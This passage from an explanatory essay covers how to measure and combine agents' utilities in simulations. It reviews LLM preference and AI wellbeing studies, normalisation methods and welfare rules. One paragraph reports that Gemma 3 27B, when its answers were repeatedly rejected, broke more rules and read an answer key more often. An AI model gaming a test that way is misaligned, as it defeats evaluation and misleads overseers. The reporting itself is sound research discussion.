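Suppose villager A chooses X over Y 88 times in 100, and Y over Z 73 times in 100. With $\tau$ at 1, the utility gap between X and Y is ln(88/12), or about 2, and the gap between Y and Z is ln(73/27), or about 1. The gap between X and Z should then be about 3, so A should choose X over Z about 95 times in 100. If A does, one set of utilities fits all three comparisons, but if A chooses X over Z only 60 times in 100, no set fits them well.

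The choices determine only the gaps between utilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. The unit comes from the noise, which causes trouble when several agents' utilities go into one sum. Suppose B and C each choose Z over Y, and Y over X, 73 times in 100. With Y at zero for everyone, the fitted utilities are as follows:

| Policy | A | B | C | Sum | Sum with A at half the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
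| X | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Policy Z wins. If somebody then halves A's temperature, A chooses X over Y about 98 times in 100, and a designer who still assumes that $\tau$ is 1 infers utility gaps twice as large for A. Policy X now wins, although A's logits have not changed. The designer could correct for a temperature setting, but an agent's answers may also vary for reasons unrelated to any setting. Unless some rescaling removes the effect, an agent that chooses more consistently counts for more in the comparison between policies.

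Buchanan and Foster tested whether the logits behave like utilities. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures risk. In open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, they read the logits directly. For the others, they estimated utilities from repeated choices. They assumed that a portfolio's utility is $\mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$, where a higher $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. One sample question offers a choice between a portfolio with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and one with a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. A chooser with a $\beta$ above about 1.67 prefers the safer portfolio.

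The models were almost perfectly coherent in how they responded to the economic content of the choices. They preferred higher returns at lower risk, and their preferences were almost never circular. As the portfolios changed gradually, the models switched preference where an agent with a stable utility would. Every model was risk-averse, though the degree varied by developer.

Features that should not matter also had an effect. Moving a portfolio within the menu could change its apparent value, and adding a third portfolio worse than both of the others could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two. A designer can reduce the first problem by asking every question in both orders. If A picks X over Y 88 times in 100 when X comes first and 73 times when it comes second, the two gaps are about 2 and 1, and their average of 1.5 cancels a constant bias towards the first place. Swapping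 the order does not correct for the effect of an added option. In the village, adding a policy that everybody dislikes to the ballot as a fourth option could change the gap between X and Y, and therefore the sum.

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not. Designers who only want to predict which option an agent will take can often accept this, because the instability shows up mainly when two options are close, but it rules out adding utilities across agents, since the sum consists of intensities. The tests cover one-token answers about financial risk, so preferences in other choices might be more or less stable.

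Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned a model, training it further on selected examples until its choices closely matched a degree of risk aversion they had picked in advance. The utility fitted to those choices was accurate because they had trained the model to show that risk aversion.

### The AI Wellbeing study

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren, Kunyang Li, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues combine self-reports, choices and behaviour to study 56 models. They measure what they call functional wellbeing, the degree to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. The experiences are mostly conversations, such as helping a user write a letter or fabricate an insurance claim. The study takes no position on whether today's systems are conscious.

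They fitted one score for experiences and another for decisions, and also collected self-reported ratings. The three measures agreed more closely in larger models. There would be no reason to expect this if the models' expressions of pleasure and displeasure were random mimicry.

Martorell and Bianchi found no such improvement with size, but they compared ratings with a model's internal activity before any question, and their largest model was small by current standards. Ren and colleagues compared a model's answers with one another. Answers can agree for reasons other than welfare, such as a consistent idea of what a helpful assistant ought to like, and larger models may have a more consistent idea. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports that Ren told a journalist that training may have taught the models to produce some of these responses.

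Measurements can also agree within each model and still compare models poorly. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) applied five measuring instruments to eight models and 15 outcomes. Of the part of the preferences specific to a particular model, 87.6 per cent depended on the instrument used. In artificial data with no instrument effect, the figure rarely exceeded 36.5 per cent. The researchers estimated that a reliable profile of a single model would take about 38 instruments, but only four families of instruments exist. If nearly all models like gratitude and dislike abuse, every instrument will find that common pattern, but comparing villagers that run on different models requires measuring how those models differ.

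Ren and colleagues also report a zero point, a threshold below which a model consistently treats an experience as bad. Forced choices between experiences cannot supply it, for the reason given above, so it needs other evidence. In principle, one could look for an experience that an agent is indifferent between having and skipping. The study offers behavioural support of this sort. Researchers gave the models a tool for ending conversations, and the models used it significantly more often in very negative ones. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the study, notes that larger models did so even more.

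The walk-through attributes these average scores to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Above zero | Score | Below zero | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 | Nonsensical input | −0.04 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 | Writing bad news | −0.12 |
| Writing good news | +1.09 | Playing a girlfriend or boyfriend | −0.29 |
| Giving life guidance | +0.88 | Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
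| Providing therapy | +0.75 | Sexual requests | −0.38 |
| Coding or debugging | +0.70 | Assisting deception or fraud | −1.13 |
| Formatting data | +0.50 | Producing web spam for search engines | −1.17 |
| Legal or compliance tasks | +0.13 | Violent threats from the user | −1.33 |
| | | User in crisis | −1.34 |
| | | Jailbreak attempts | −1.63 |

Jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, get lower utility scores than conversations with a person in crisis. Ren and colleagues speculate that safety training may have changed how the model values experiences as well as what it writes. If so, the developer partly set the utilities by choosing what to train against, much as Buchanan and Foster did on purpose.

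In one experiment, Ren and colleagues started with images of random noise and gradually adjusted the pixels so that a model would prefer the images more strongly in forced choices. The results still look like static to a person, but models ranked them above nearly all of 644 written descriptions, including one of a cure for cancer. Self-reported wellbeing also rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7. In a game with four unlabelled options, one model picked the option that showed it these images in 82 of 100 rounds, compared with the 25 expected by chance.

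Because the researchers optimised only the forced choices, the movement of the other measures is good evidence that the measures have a common cause. The result also gives designers reason to be careful about using a fitted score as a goal, since a morality system that maximised it might choose to show everybody in the village static.

### An index that needs no common unit

Ren and colleagues built the AI Wellbeing Index to compare models. They gave each model the same 500 realistic conversations and calculated the share that were not confidently negative for that model. Among the leading models, Grok 4.2 scored highest and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest. In every family they tested, the smaller model scored higher than the larger one.

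An index of this kind avoids the problem of units. Multiplying all of one model's utilities by ten would leave every negative experience negative, so the index would not change. But comparing models requires their zero points to mean the same thing. Of the 18 categories in the table, 8 (44 per cent) are above zero. If the zero were 0.35 lower, four more categories, from nonsensical input to tedious tasks, would be above it and the share would be 67 per cent, even though the order of the categories and the gaps between them would not change.

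Ren explains the difference between small and large models by suggesting that larger ones may register rudeness more acutely and find tedious tasks more boring. The same pattern could appear if the zero point were lower on the smaller models' scales. Noise could also produce it, because an index that counts only confidently negative experiences tends to count fewer of them for a model whose answers are less consistent.

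On the original village table, the index would contradict the plain sum. If a utility of 5 marked the boundary between good and bad for all three agents, X would score one third because only A reaches it, while Y and Z would have perfect scores because everyone does. If the boundary were 6, C would fall below it under Y, and only Z would have a perfect score. The index ignores how far each agent is from the boundary, so A's 90 under X counts no more than A's 10 under Z.

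### Whether models work for what they choose

People usually put more effort into getting what they want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as saving 1,000 people of a given nationality, saving 60 giant pandas, or adopting a particular policy. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

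They then gave each model writing tasks, framed as a competition. In one prompt, a win would lead a sponsor to fund an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking. In the matching prompt, the outcome came from the bottom third. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. A panel of three language models judged the two pieces without knowing which outcome went with which. Zhou and Ackerman repeated this for 8,400 pairs and ran similar contests with other changes to the prompt:

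| Change to the prompt | Share of decided contests won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome instead of a low-utility one | 51.2% |
| Added plea for maximum effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The figure for high-utility outcomes is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The plea for effort helped reliably in 25 of the 28.

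The plea for effort produced clearly better writing than the ordinary prompt, so the models were not already writing as well as they could. The high-utility outcomes did no better than the ordinary prompt, and larger gaps in utility did not bring larger improvements. The models may have recognised the competition as fictional. In *Do LLMs have desires*, a discussion of the study, the researchers reply that harmful outcomes in the same fictional frame did change the writing, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. However, they did not test the most advanced models, and a model could suspect that the competition was fictional without writing so.

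The researchers conclude that preferences from paired choices should not count as evidence of emotions or of pleasant and unpleasant experience. This is reasonable, but the numbers may still measure something, since a person can sincerely want a disease to disappear and yet translate a paragraph no better when told that a cure depends on it. The choices were also between distant events, whereas the village simulation requires utilities for what happens to the villagers themselves.

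Some evidence suggests that a model's situation affects its behaviour in ways other than ending unpleasant conversations. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers. The model showed more signs of frustration and broke more rules, and the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. They describe the results as preliminary. One of their tests for whether a state can be interpreted as welfare is whether it predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and Gemma's frustration arguably passes. By contrast, Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities predicted further choices very well but failed to predict effort, so on present evidence they summarise how a model answers a certain kind of question.

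### The character and the model

One language model can play all three villagers, each from its own description. If the designer questions the model as it plays A, B and C, the answers can give three different sets of utilities. Questioning the model outside any role gives only one set, which doesn't distinguish the villagers.

The character's utility and the model's can even have opposite signs. Suppose A is a swindler, and policy X lets him cheat B out of his savings. When asked in character, A reports that he is delighted. But the model has to write the swindler's lies, and assisting deception has a score of −1.13 in the table for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That score comes from conversations with users, and the score for writing a fictional villager's lies may differ. A designer could enter a high number for A or a negative one for the model, and both would be accurate.

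Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, commented on the AI Wellbeing study in Gioino's report. He says it remains unclear whether a system's apparent feelings are its own or those of a character it plays, such as a helpful assistant. He warns against "hitting the wrong target" by taking the assistant's apparent interests at face value without asking what, if anything, is good or bad for the system behind it. He thinks it is premature to be highly confident either way about whether these systems have welfare.

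In *AI Wellbeing*, which predates Ren's work of the same title, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that what they call an artificial language agent has wellbeing and does not need consciousness to have it. Their argument depends on whether such an agent has beliefs and desires. In a simulated village where one model plays every character, character A may want X while character B wants Z, so it is natural to assign desires to each character separately.

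A simulation's score would ordinarily measure the utility of the characters. The village table has a column for each inhabitant, and a designer who wants to know how well the village is doing is interested in A, B and C. Measuring the model's utility would require a different table, with one column for each model or perhaps for each running copy of it. Whether a score describes characters or models is a separate question from whether, and how much, either matters morally.

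A designer who chooses to measure the characters' utility may still have trouble measuring each character separately. Martorell and Bianchi found that ratings changed little when they asked how the user seemed instead of how the model felt. In a scene with several villagers, a rating of C's happiness might therefore reflect the mood of the whole conversation. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that current models do not keep a character consistent over long interactions, so A's reports at timestep 1,000 may come from a character that no longer matches the designer's description.

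In a simulation, the designer can directly check whether a measure tracks the character or the model by changing one and keeping the other. If the designer keeps character A's description but has a different model play the part, a measure of A's happiness should stay roughly the same. The noise images fail this check, since an image that raises one model's scores has little or no effect on another's. If the designer keeps the model but gives it a new character, a measure of the character should change and a measure of the model should not.

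## Putting different agents' utilities on a common scale

Even if the village table describes each villager's preferences perfectly, its three columns may be in three different units. A's numbers run from 10 to 90 and B's from 2 to 9. This could be because A has far more at stake than B, or only because somebody wrote A's preferences on a larger scale.

### What an agent's choices can fix

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions behaves as if it gave every outcome a number and always chose the gamble with the highest expected value. A gamble's expected value is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The first two conditions are that the agent can compare any two gambles (completeness) and that its preferences never run in a circle (transitivity).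 The third is that if it prefers a good outcome to a middling one and the middling one to a bad one, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive to it as the middling outcome (continuity). The fourth is that if it prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportions doesn't change its preference (independence).

The proof also shows how to find the numbers. The designer gives the agent's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. For any outcome in between, the designer finds the probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. That $p$ is the outcome's utility. In the village, A is indifferent between policy Y and a fair coin toss between X and Z, so Y gets 0.5. B likes Z best and is indifferent between Y and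 a 4 in 7 chance of Z, so for B, Y gets about 0.57.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If the designer had started with 10 and 90, A's utility for Y would have been 50, as in the village table. Any transformation $a u + b$, with $a$ above zero, changes the expected value of every gamble in the same way and so keeps the gambles in the same order. A's choices therefore show that Y's utility is halfway between those of Z and X, but not how large the gap between Z and X is compared with any gap between B's utilities.

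Dividing A's numbers by 10 gives 9, 5 and 1. A would still make exactly the same choices, but the village sums become 14 for X, 16 for Y and 17 for Z, so the winner moves from X to Z. Adding 1,000 to A's numbers would have no such effect, because every policy's total would rise by 1,000. For a plain sum over a fixed set of agents, only the units matter. If B's and C's units are equal, the winner depends on the exchange rate between their units and A's:

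| One unit of A's utility counts as | Winner |
|---|---|
| More than 0.15 of B's or C's units | X |
| Between 0.125 and 0.15 | Y |
| Less than 0.125 | Z |

### Rescaling by the best and worst outcomes

Range normalisation sets the exchange rates by giving every agent's worst option 0 and its best option 1:

$$s_i(u_i(x)) = \frac{u_i(x) - \min u_i}{\max u_i - \min u_i}$$

| Policy | A | B | C | Sum |
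|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 1.57 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Policy Z wins once each agent's utilities are rescaled to span the same range. A's utilities originally spanned 80 units, B's 7 and C's 4, so one of A's original units now counts as much as about 0.09 of B's or 0.05 of C's.

Economists call summing these rescaled utilities relative utilitarianism. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives a practical reason for using it, which is that an agent can no longer overshadow the others by reporting enormous utilities. It can still exaggerate within the range, a problem covered in a later section. The method also treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for everyone, regardless of how intense their preferences are. If the worst policy would make one villager lose a hat and another lose a leg, both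 losses count as 1. Gandjour accepts this objection in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (2024).

The scores also depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose someone adds a disastrous policy W, which gives A a utility of 10 and B and C −40 each. B and C like W least of all, and A likes it no better than Z. With W on the list, the scores are:

| Policy | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
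| X | 1 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 2.77 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 2.40 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking of X, Y and Z has reversed, although no villager's preferences among them have changed. Adding W stretches B's range from 7 units to 49, which shrinks the differences between B's other scores to a seventh of their former size. C's differences shrink to about a twelfth, and A's stay the same because W is no worse for A than Z already was. Adding an option within every villager's existing range would have left these scores unchanged.

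According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), the economist Kenneth Arrow noticed this sensitivity in 1951. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers who build automatic systems that share out scarce resources, treats it as an opening for manipulation. In its example, two agents' costs under three options are (2, 4), (4, 2) and (3, 3). Dividing each agent's costs by their range leaves the first two options tied. If the third option's costs change to (1, 8), the first option beats the second, though the costs of those two options are the same as before. In the village, a supporter of X could make X win by proposing W.

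Peitler and Schlag (2024) reply in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that an unchosen disaster can provide useful information. They borrow a case about five kindergarten children. Under one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer the first option, and a planner who looked only at those preferences might choose it. But if the planner also considers what each of the four would think of dying, the extra toy is a tiny gain on that child's own scale.

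The argument works because every child has a comparable disaster to set the scale, and most people would consider one child's death as bad as another's. Policy W is a disaster for B and C but not for A. Suppose the designer adds a policy V that banishes A, with utilities of −310 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. A's range grows from 80 to 400, and the sums become 2.772 for X, 2.796 for Y and 2.800 for Z, so Z narrowly wins again.

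Peitler and Schlag distinguish two ways to choose the range. A planner can use only the options currently available, or every option possible in the setting. With the wider set, proposing W doesn't affect the ranking, because W already counted. But somebody has to decide which disasters are possible, and in a simulation the designer can make almost anything possible. Peitler and Schlag also prove that each version is the only rule satisfying a list of reasonable conditions, including that the planner respects unanimous preferences and ignores the agents' identities. Their proof requires at least $2n + 4$ possible options for $n$ agents, or ten for this village. With fewer than seven options, other rules would satisfy the conditions too.

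### Rescaling by the spread of outcomes

Range normalisation uses only an agent's two most extreme options. Variance normalisation uses all of them, by measuring how far each utility lies from the agent's average and dividing by the standard deviation:

$$s_i(u_i(x)) = \frac{u_i(x) - \bar u_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Dividing each agent's utilities by their standard deviation gives them a variance of 1. If an agent pushes its reported scores to the extremes, its standard deviation rises and its scores are divided by a larger number, so exaggeration is less rewarding than under range normalisation. In the village, the sums are −1.28 for X, 0.12 for Y and 1.16 for Z. If the designer adds W and treats the four policies as equally likely, the sums become 2.37 for X, 1.47 for Y and 0.51 for Z, so this method also reverses the ranking.

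The designer can reduce the influence of unlikely disasters by weighting each policy by its probability when calculating the mean and standard deviation. If the other three policies are equally likely, Z wins when W has a probability of 1 in 1,000, but X wins by a small margin when that probability is 1 in 100. The choice between X and Z would then depend on the estimated probability of W, even though no villager prefers W to either of them.

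The same issue arises when utilities describe features of an outcome instead of whole policies. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's values as a list of weights on such features. Before averaging the lists, it rescales each one to the same Euclidean length, so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. It notes that one could make the weights add up to 1 instead. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about the first of two features and another cares equally about both. The first method gives them weights of (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and the second gives (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Suppose also that outcome A has 1 unit of the first feature and outcome B has 2.7 units of the second. The two stakeholders' scores add up to 1.71 for A and 1.91 for B under the first method, but 1.50 for A and 1.35 for B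 under the second, so the choice of method changes which outcome ranks higher.

### A shared good or a smallest step

A designer can also look for something outside the agents to serve as a measuring rod. If everyone wants sugar, the designer can find how much one more unit of it adds to each agent's utility, call that amount $k_i$, and divide:

$$s_i(u_i(x)) = \frac{u_i(x)}{k_i}$$

Suppose an extra unit of sugar adds 10 to A's utility and an extra unit of spice adds 5, while either adds 1 to each of the others'. The village sums for X, Y and Z are then 14, 16 and 17 when measured in sugar, so Z ranks highest, but 23, 21 and 18 when measured in spice, so X ranks highest. Peitler and Schlag prove a similar result for economists' usual measure of consumer welfare, which counts everyone's gains in a single good. When people value two goods at different rates, the better allocation can depend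 on which good the economist counts in.

Peitler and Schlag also show that a measuring rod such as money can favour a different policy from range normalisation. In their example, a firm charges students $20 and adults $35 for the same product, but would charge everyone $30 if the law required a single price. Consumer surplus is the amount buyers would have been willing to pay minus the amount they pay. Under a single price, the students' surplus falls from $10,000 to $2,500 and the adults' rises from $61,250 to $80,000, so the single price is better by $11,250. Range normalisation rescales each group's surplus from 0 to 1, where 1 is the surplus at a price equal to the firm's cost. On this scale, the students fall from 0.25 to 0.06 and the adults rise only from 0.25 to 0.33, so separate prices are better if there are as many students as adults.

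The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as a unit, equal for everyone. If A notices only differences of 10 or more and the others notice differences of 1, the designer divides A's utilities by 10, and Z wins. But a wine taster who can tell fifty vintages apart does not necessarily care more about wine than a thirsty guest who can tell only red from white.

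In a program, the smallest step may also depend on an arbitrary choice about how to store the number. If the designer had recorded A's satisfaction to one decimal place instead of rounding it to the nearest ten, A's smallest step would be 0.1, its weight in the sum would be a hundred times as large, and X would win. The noise in language models' answers likewise sets the unit of the utilities fitted to their choices, which is why halving A's temperature changed the winner in the earlier example.

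### Standing in another agent's place

The economist John Harsanyi proposed comparing people's utilities through an impartial observer, who imagines having an equal chance of being any member of society, with that person's circumstances and preferences. Since one observer ranks all these lives, it may seem that they must fall on a single scale.

A designer could write such an observer into the village, but would have to decide whose preferences it uses. If the observer fully adopts A's preferences, it will reproduce A's own numbers, in A's arbitrary unit. Harsanyi proposed using conversion ratios to put everyone's utilities in a common unit, but somebody has to supply the ratios. If the observer keeps its own preferences, its scores for A, B and C share a unit, but they measure how much the observer likes each villager's circumstances. An observer that dislikes crowds might give a low score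 to a policy that moves A into a busy market, even if A loves the market. Gandjour points out that Harsanyi himself wanted to define each person's interests by that person's own preferences.

Gandjour discusses a later proposal by Adler that tries to avoid the dilemma by having the observer rank a person's possible outcomes out of sympathy, without imagining being that person. Adler argues that some attributes are impossible to imagine acquiring. An observer born in 1980, for instance, cannot take on the life of someone born in the first century BC. A simulated observer would escape this difficulty, since the designer can load any agent's birth date and history into it. But Gandjour concludes that the sympathetic observer can support only ordinal comparisons between people. It might rank A's life above B's without determining how much one gains compared with what the other loses, which adding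 up their utilities requires.

If all three villagers act as observers, the designer can at least check whether their comparisons are consistent. As the concert ticket example showed, two people can agree under any exchange rate, so their agreement proves little. Narens and Luce propose a test with three people. Suppose A and B, without C, agree that one of A's units is worth 0.1 of B's, and B and C, without A, agree that their units are equal. A and C should then agree that one of A's units is worth 0.1 of C's. If they settle on 0.5 instead, Z wins when the designer converts A's utilities through B, but X wins when the designer converts them directly into C's.

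Narens and Luce expected most groups of people to fail this test. In one model they built of how two people might adjust to each other, the final agreement depended on where the pair started and the order of their experiences. The test would be hard to run with people, because friends of friends tend to meet, but easy with simulated agents, since the designer could copy the villagers and put each pair in a separate run. Passing would show that the villagers' exchange rates were consistent. It would be weaker evidence that the rates were true, especially if one language model played all three villagers, because they might agree only because they shared its tendencies.

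### Changes to the world as units

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, generalise the measuring rod. In place of a good, they use a family of changes to the world, written $\varphi_t$, where $t$ is the size of the change. Making a change of size 2 and then one of size 3 must have the same result as making one of size 5. A set of utilities is comparable if some such family satisfies

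$$u_i(\varphi_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t$$

for every agent $i$, every state of the world $x$ and every feasible $t$. For example, suppose each villager's utility is the number of coins in a shared purse plus a personal term that has nothing to do with coins. Putting 3 more coins in the purse raises everyone's utility by 3, whatever the personal terms are, so the coins provide a common unit. The change doesn't have to involve a physical good. It could be a shift in the probabilities of different outcomes.

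Caradonna and Raines prove that choosing such a unit for an agent fixes all its utilities except for an added constant. They also show that, under a mild regularity condition, a set of utilities has a common unit if, from every state of the world, some small change would raise all the agents' utilities at the same rate. Finally, they prove that a planner who compares agents only through a common unit, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions for a reasonable social ranking, must rank outcomes by the unweighted sum of the comparable utilities. These results matter because economists had usually just assumed that utilities shared a unit before adding them.

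The original village fails the test because C's utility for each policy equals 7.5 minus a twentieth of A's, so A and C have opposite preferences over every pair of gambles among X, Y and Z. No change in the probabilities could please both, and rescaling their utilities wouldn't change this.

Adding policy W makes common units possible, because everyone can gain when W becomes less likely. Here are two of them, with the gains in the units of the village table:

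| Shift in probability that defines the unit | A gains | B gains | C gains | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points from W to X | 8 | 4.2 | 4.3 | X |
| 8 points from Z and 2 from W, all to X | 8 | 0.28 | 0.54 | Z |

All three villagers would gain from either shift. To use a shift as the unit, the designer divides each villager's utilities by that villager's gain from it. With the first shift as the unit, X beats Z by 12.4 to 5.0. With the second, Z beats X by 46.4 to 24.0, because B and C gain little from that shift, and dividing by their small gains makes their utilities count for much more.

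The designer has even more choice than the table suggests. For three villagers with these preferences over four policies, the designer could find a shift to match any set of positive exchange rates. Pleasing every villager becomes harder as the population grows. With 100 villagers and the same four policies, there might be no shift that pleased them all. If there were one, choosing two of the exchange rates would typically determine the other 97.

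Caradonna and Raines show that several familiar methods differ only in their choice of unit. A fixed shift of probability, like those in the table, gives a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If everyone agrees on which prize is best and which is worst, a shift from the worst to the best gives range normalisation. A change that multiplies everyone's distance from the worst prize by the same factor gives a rule that multiplies the agents' gains, which the next section takes up. Caradonna and Raines prove that, for agents who maximise expected utility and whose preferences are varied enough, the only possible units are fixed shifts, these multiplicative changes, and mixtures of the two.

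When several units remain, Caradonna and Raines accept that a planner needs a further economic or moral reason to choose among them. They add that comparable utilities do not measure how happy each person feels. Their result shows when adding utilities is coherent, and some common ways of adding them are not. In one of their examples, a planner who adds the money values of three households' welfare picks a different tax reform from a planner who uses a common unit, and no single unit could justify the money sum.

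### Sugar as the unit

Every agent in Sugarscape needs sugar, which makes it the obvious candidate for a common unit, but agents use it at different rates. In a version called *Sugarscape Leicester*, they burn between 1 and 4 units per timestep, so a given amount lasts the slowest burner four times as long as it lasts the fastest.

Suppose one policy gives 8 units of sugar to an agent that burns 1 unit per timestep, and another gives 12 units to an agent that burns 4. If utility is the amount of sugar an agent holds, the second policy is better, by 12 to 8. If utility is the number of timesteps an agent can survive on its sugar, the first is better, by 8 to 3. Both measures represent the same preferences, because each agent prefers more sugar to less.

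Both sets of utilities also pass Caradonna and Raines's test. Adding one unit of sugar to every store raises all the sugar utilities by 1. Adding one timestep's ration to every store (1 unit for the slow burner and 4 for the fast one) raises all the survival utilities by 1. When each agent cares only about its own store, the test excludes no set of utilities, because a change to the world can add a different amount to each store. Requiring a unit to add the same amount of sugar for everyone would assume that equal amounts of sugar are equally valuable, which is the point in dispute.

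The test has more force when agents share what they eat. In the version of Sugarscape with trade that comes with Mesa, a software library for agent-based models, agents judge places to move to by applying a Cobb-Douglas function to their sugar and spice. Following Epstein and Axtell, this function multiplies the two stocks together after raising each to a power that reflects the agent's metabolism:

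$$W = s^{m_s/m}\, p^{m_p/m}, \qquad m = m_s + m_p$$

Here $s$ and $p$ are the stocks of sugar and spice, and $m_s$ and $m_p$ are the amounts the agent burns. Suppose several such agents share one granary. Caradonna and Raines show that, for three agents with different powers, any common unit that works at every level of stock must multiply the stocks, so a unit that adds a fixed amount of sugar never works.

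Logarithms make the reason easier to see because they turn the multiplication into addition. An agent that burns 1 sugar and 3 spice has logarithmic utility $\tfrac14 \ln s + \tfrac34 \ln p$, where $s$ and $p$ are its stocks of sugar and spice. One more unit of sugar raises this by 0.024 when the agent holds 10 units of sugar and by 0.0025 when it holds 100. Doubling both stocks raises it by 0.69 whatever their starting size, and the increase is the same for an agent that burns 3 sugar and 1 spice.

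But doubling the sugar alone would also serve as a unit. It raises the first agent's utility by 0.17 and the second's by 0.52, so dividing each agent's utility by its gain would triple the first agent's weight relative to the second's. Doubling the spice alone would have the opposite effect. The designer can rule out adding sugar on mathematical grounds, but needs some other reason to choose between doubling the sugar, the spice or both.

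### Stipulating the scale

If several units pass every formal test, the designer may simply pick one. The cognitive scientist Louis Narens and the philosopher Brian Skyrms defend a version of this idea in a 2020 book on the foundations of utility, and Browning and Veit (2021) review their argument in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*. Narens and Skyrms believe that people have always compared utilities by convention without realising it, and they suggest making the convention explicit. The people concerned would discuss how many of one person's units should equal one of another's, and could reach different answers depending on their goodwill. In the authors' words, "interpersonal comparisons then have a moral status rather than a factual one".

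Browning and Veit find it hard to believe that there is no fact about whose pain is worse. They argue that the biology of pleasure and pain, together with people's similar bodies and shared evolutionary history, could be the basis for real facts about how intense one person's feelings are compared with another's, even if nobody can measure them yet. This argument is weaker for simulated agents such as those in Sugarscape, which have no nervous systems and whose only common origin is their designer's code.

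This gives designers a better claim to set the scale than anyone has for humans, at least when an agent is a few lines of code with a sugar store. Declaring A's units equal to B's then resembles a rule that a goal in football counts as one point, and it would be odd to ask whether a goal is really worth more than that.

However, stipulating a common scale lets the designer add up the utilities without showing that the comparison is true. If a second programmer rescaled A's satisfaction to run from 1 to 9 instead of from 10 to 90, and divided every threshold in A's code by ten, all three villagers would act exactly as before in every run, but the sum would pick Z instead of X. If the designer wanted to claim that A is better off than B, and not just that A has a higher score, the program's behaviour would support both versions equally well. This objection matters most when the agents stand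 in for real people or might have welfare of their own, because there may then be a fact about who is better off, and the stipulation could be wrong about it.

Hall and colleagues suggest that designers determine which comparisons between agents they can justify, choose a rule for combining utilities that relies only on those comparisons, and report both. In their example, the operator of an electricity grid has to limit how much solar power several households feed in. If all the households have identical panels and pay the same tariff, the operator can reasonably treat losing a unit of power as equally bad for each. If their losses depend on private circumstances that the operator can't check, it should choose a rule that doesn't compare units of utility between households.

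By the same standard, a designer has a good reason to give two villagers equal units if they run on identical code with identical needs. The reason weakens if one burns four times as much sugar as the other. (Whether copies and agents with different capacities should count equally is a question about moral weights.)

A stipulation can also be deliberately imprecise. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, develops a middle position that he traces to the economist Amartya Sen. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. People can answer without an exact exchange rate, because the answer is the same at any rate they would seriously consider. In the village, a designer who stipulates only that one of A's units is worth between 0.02 and 0.12 of B's or C's can choose Z, which wins throughout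 that range. If the range were 0.05 to 0.2, each of the three policies would win somewhere in it.

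## Choosing a rule to add up or combine utilities

Even if the designer has settled on a common scale and trusts the numbers in the village table, there are many ways to combine three utilities into one score. Economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson gave the social welfare function its general form, which allows almost any formula. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) notes that choosing a specific formula requires a value judgment. Mathematics can narrow the choice, because some formulas depend on comparisons between agents that the designer may have no grounds to make.

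### Four rules

The sum adds up the agents' utilities. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, who used it to analyse bargaining, multiplies them. The maximin rule, usually associated with the philosopher John Rawls, finds the worst-off agent under each policy and chooses the policy under which that agent's utility is highest. In the village, each of these rules has a different winner:

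| Policy | A, B, C | Sum | Product | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90, 2, 3 | **95** | 540 | 2 |
| Y | 50, 6, 5 | 61 | **1,500** | 5 |
| Z | 10, 9, 7 | 26 | 630 | **7** |

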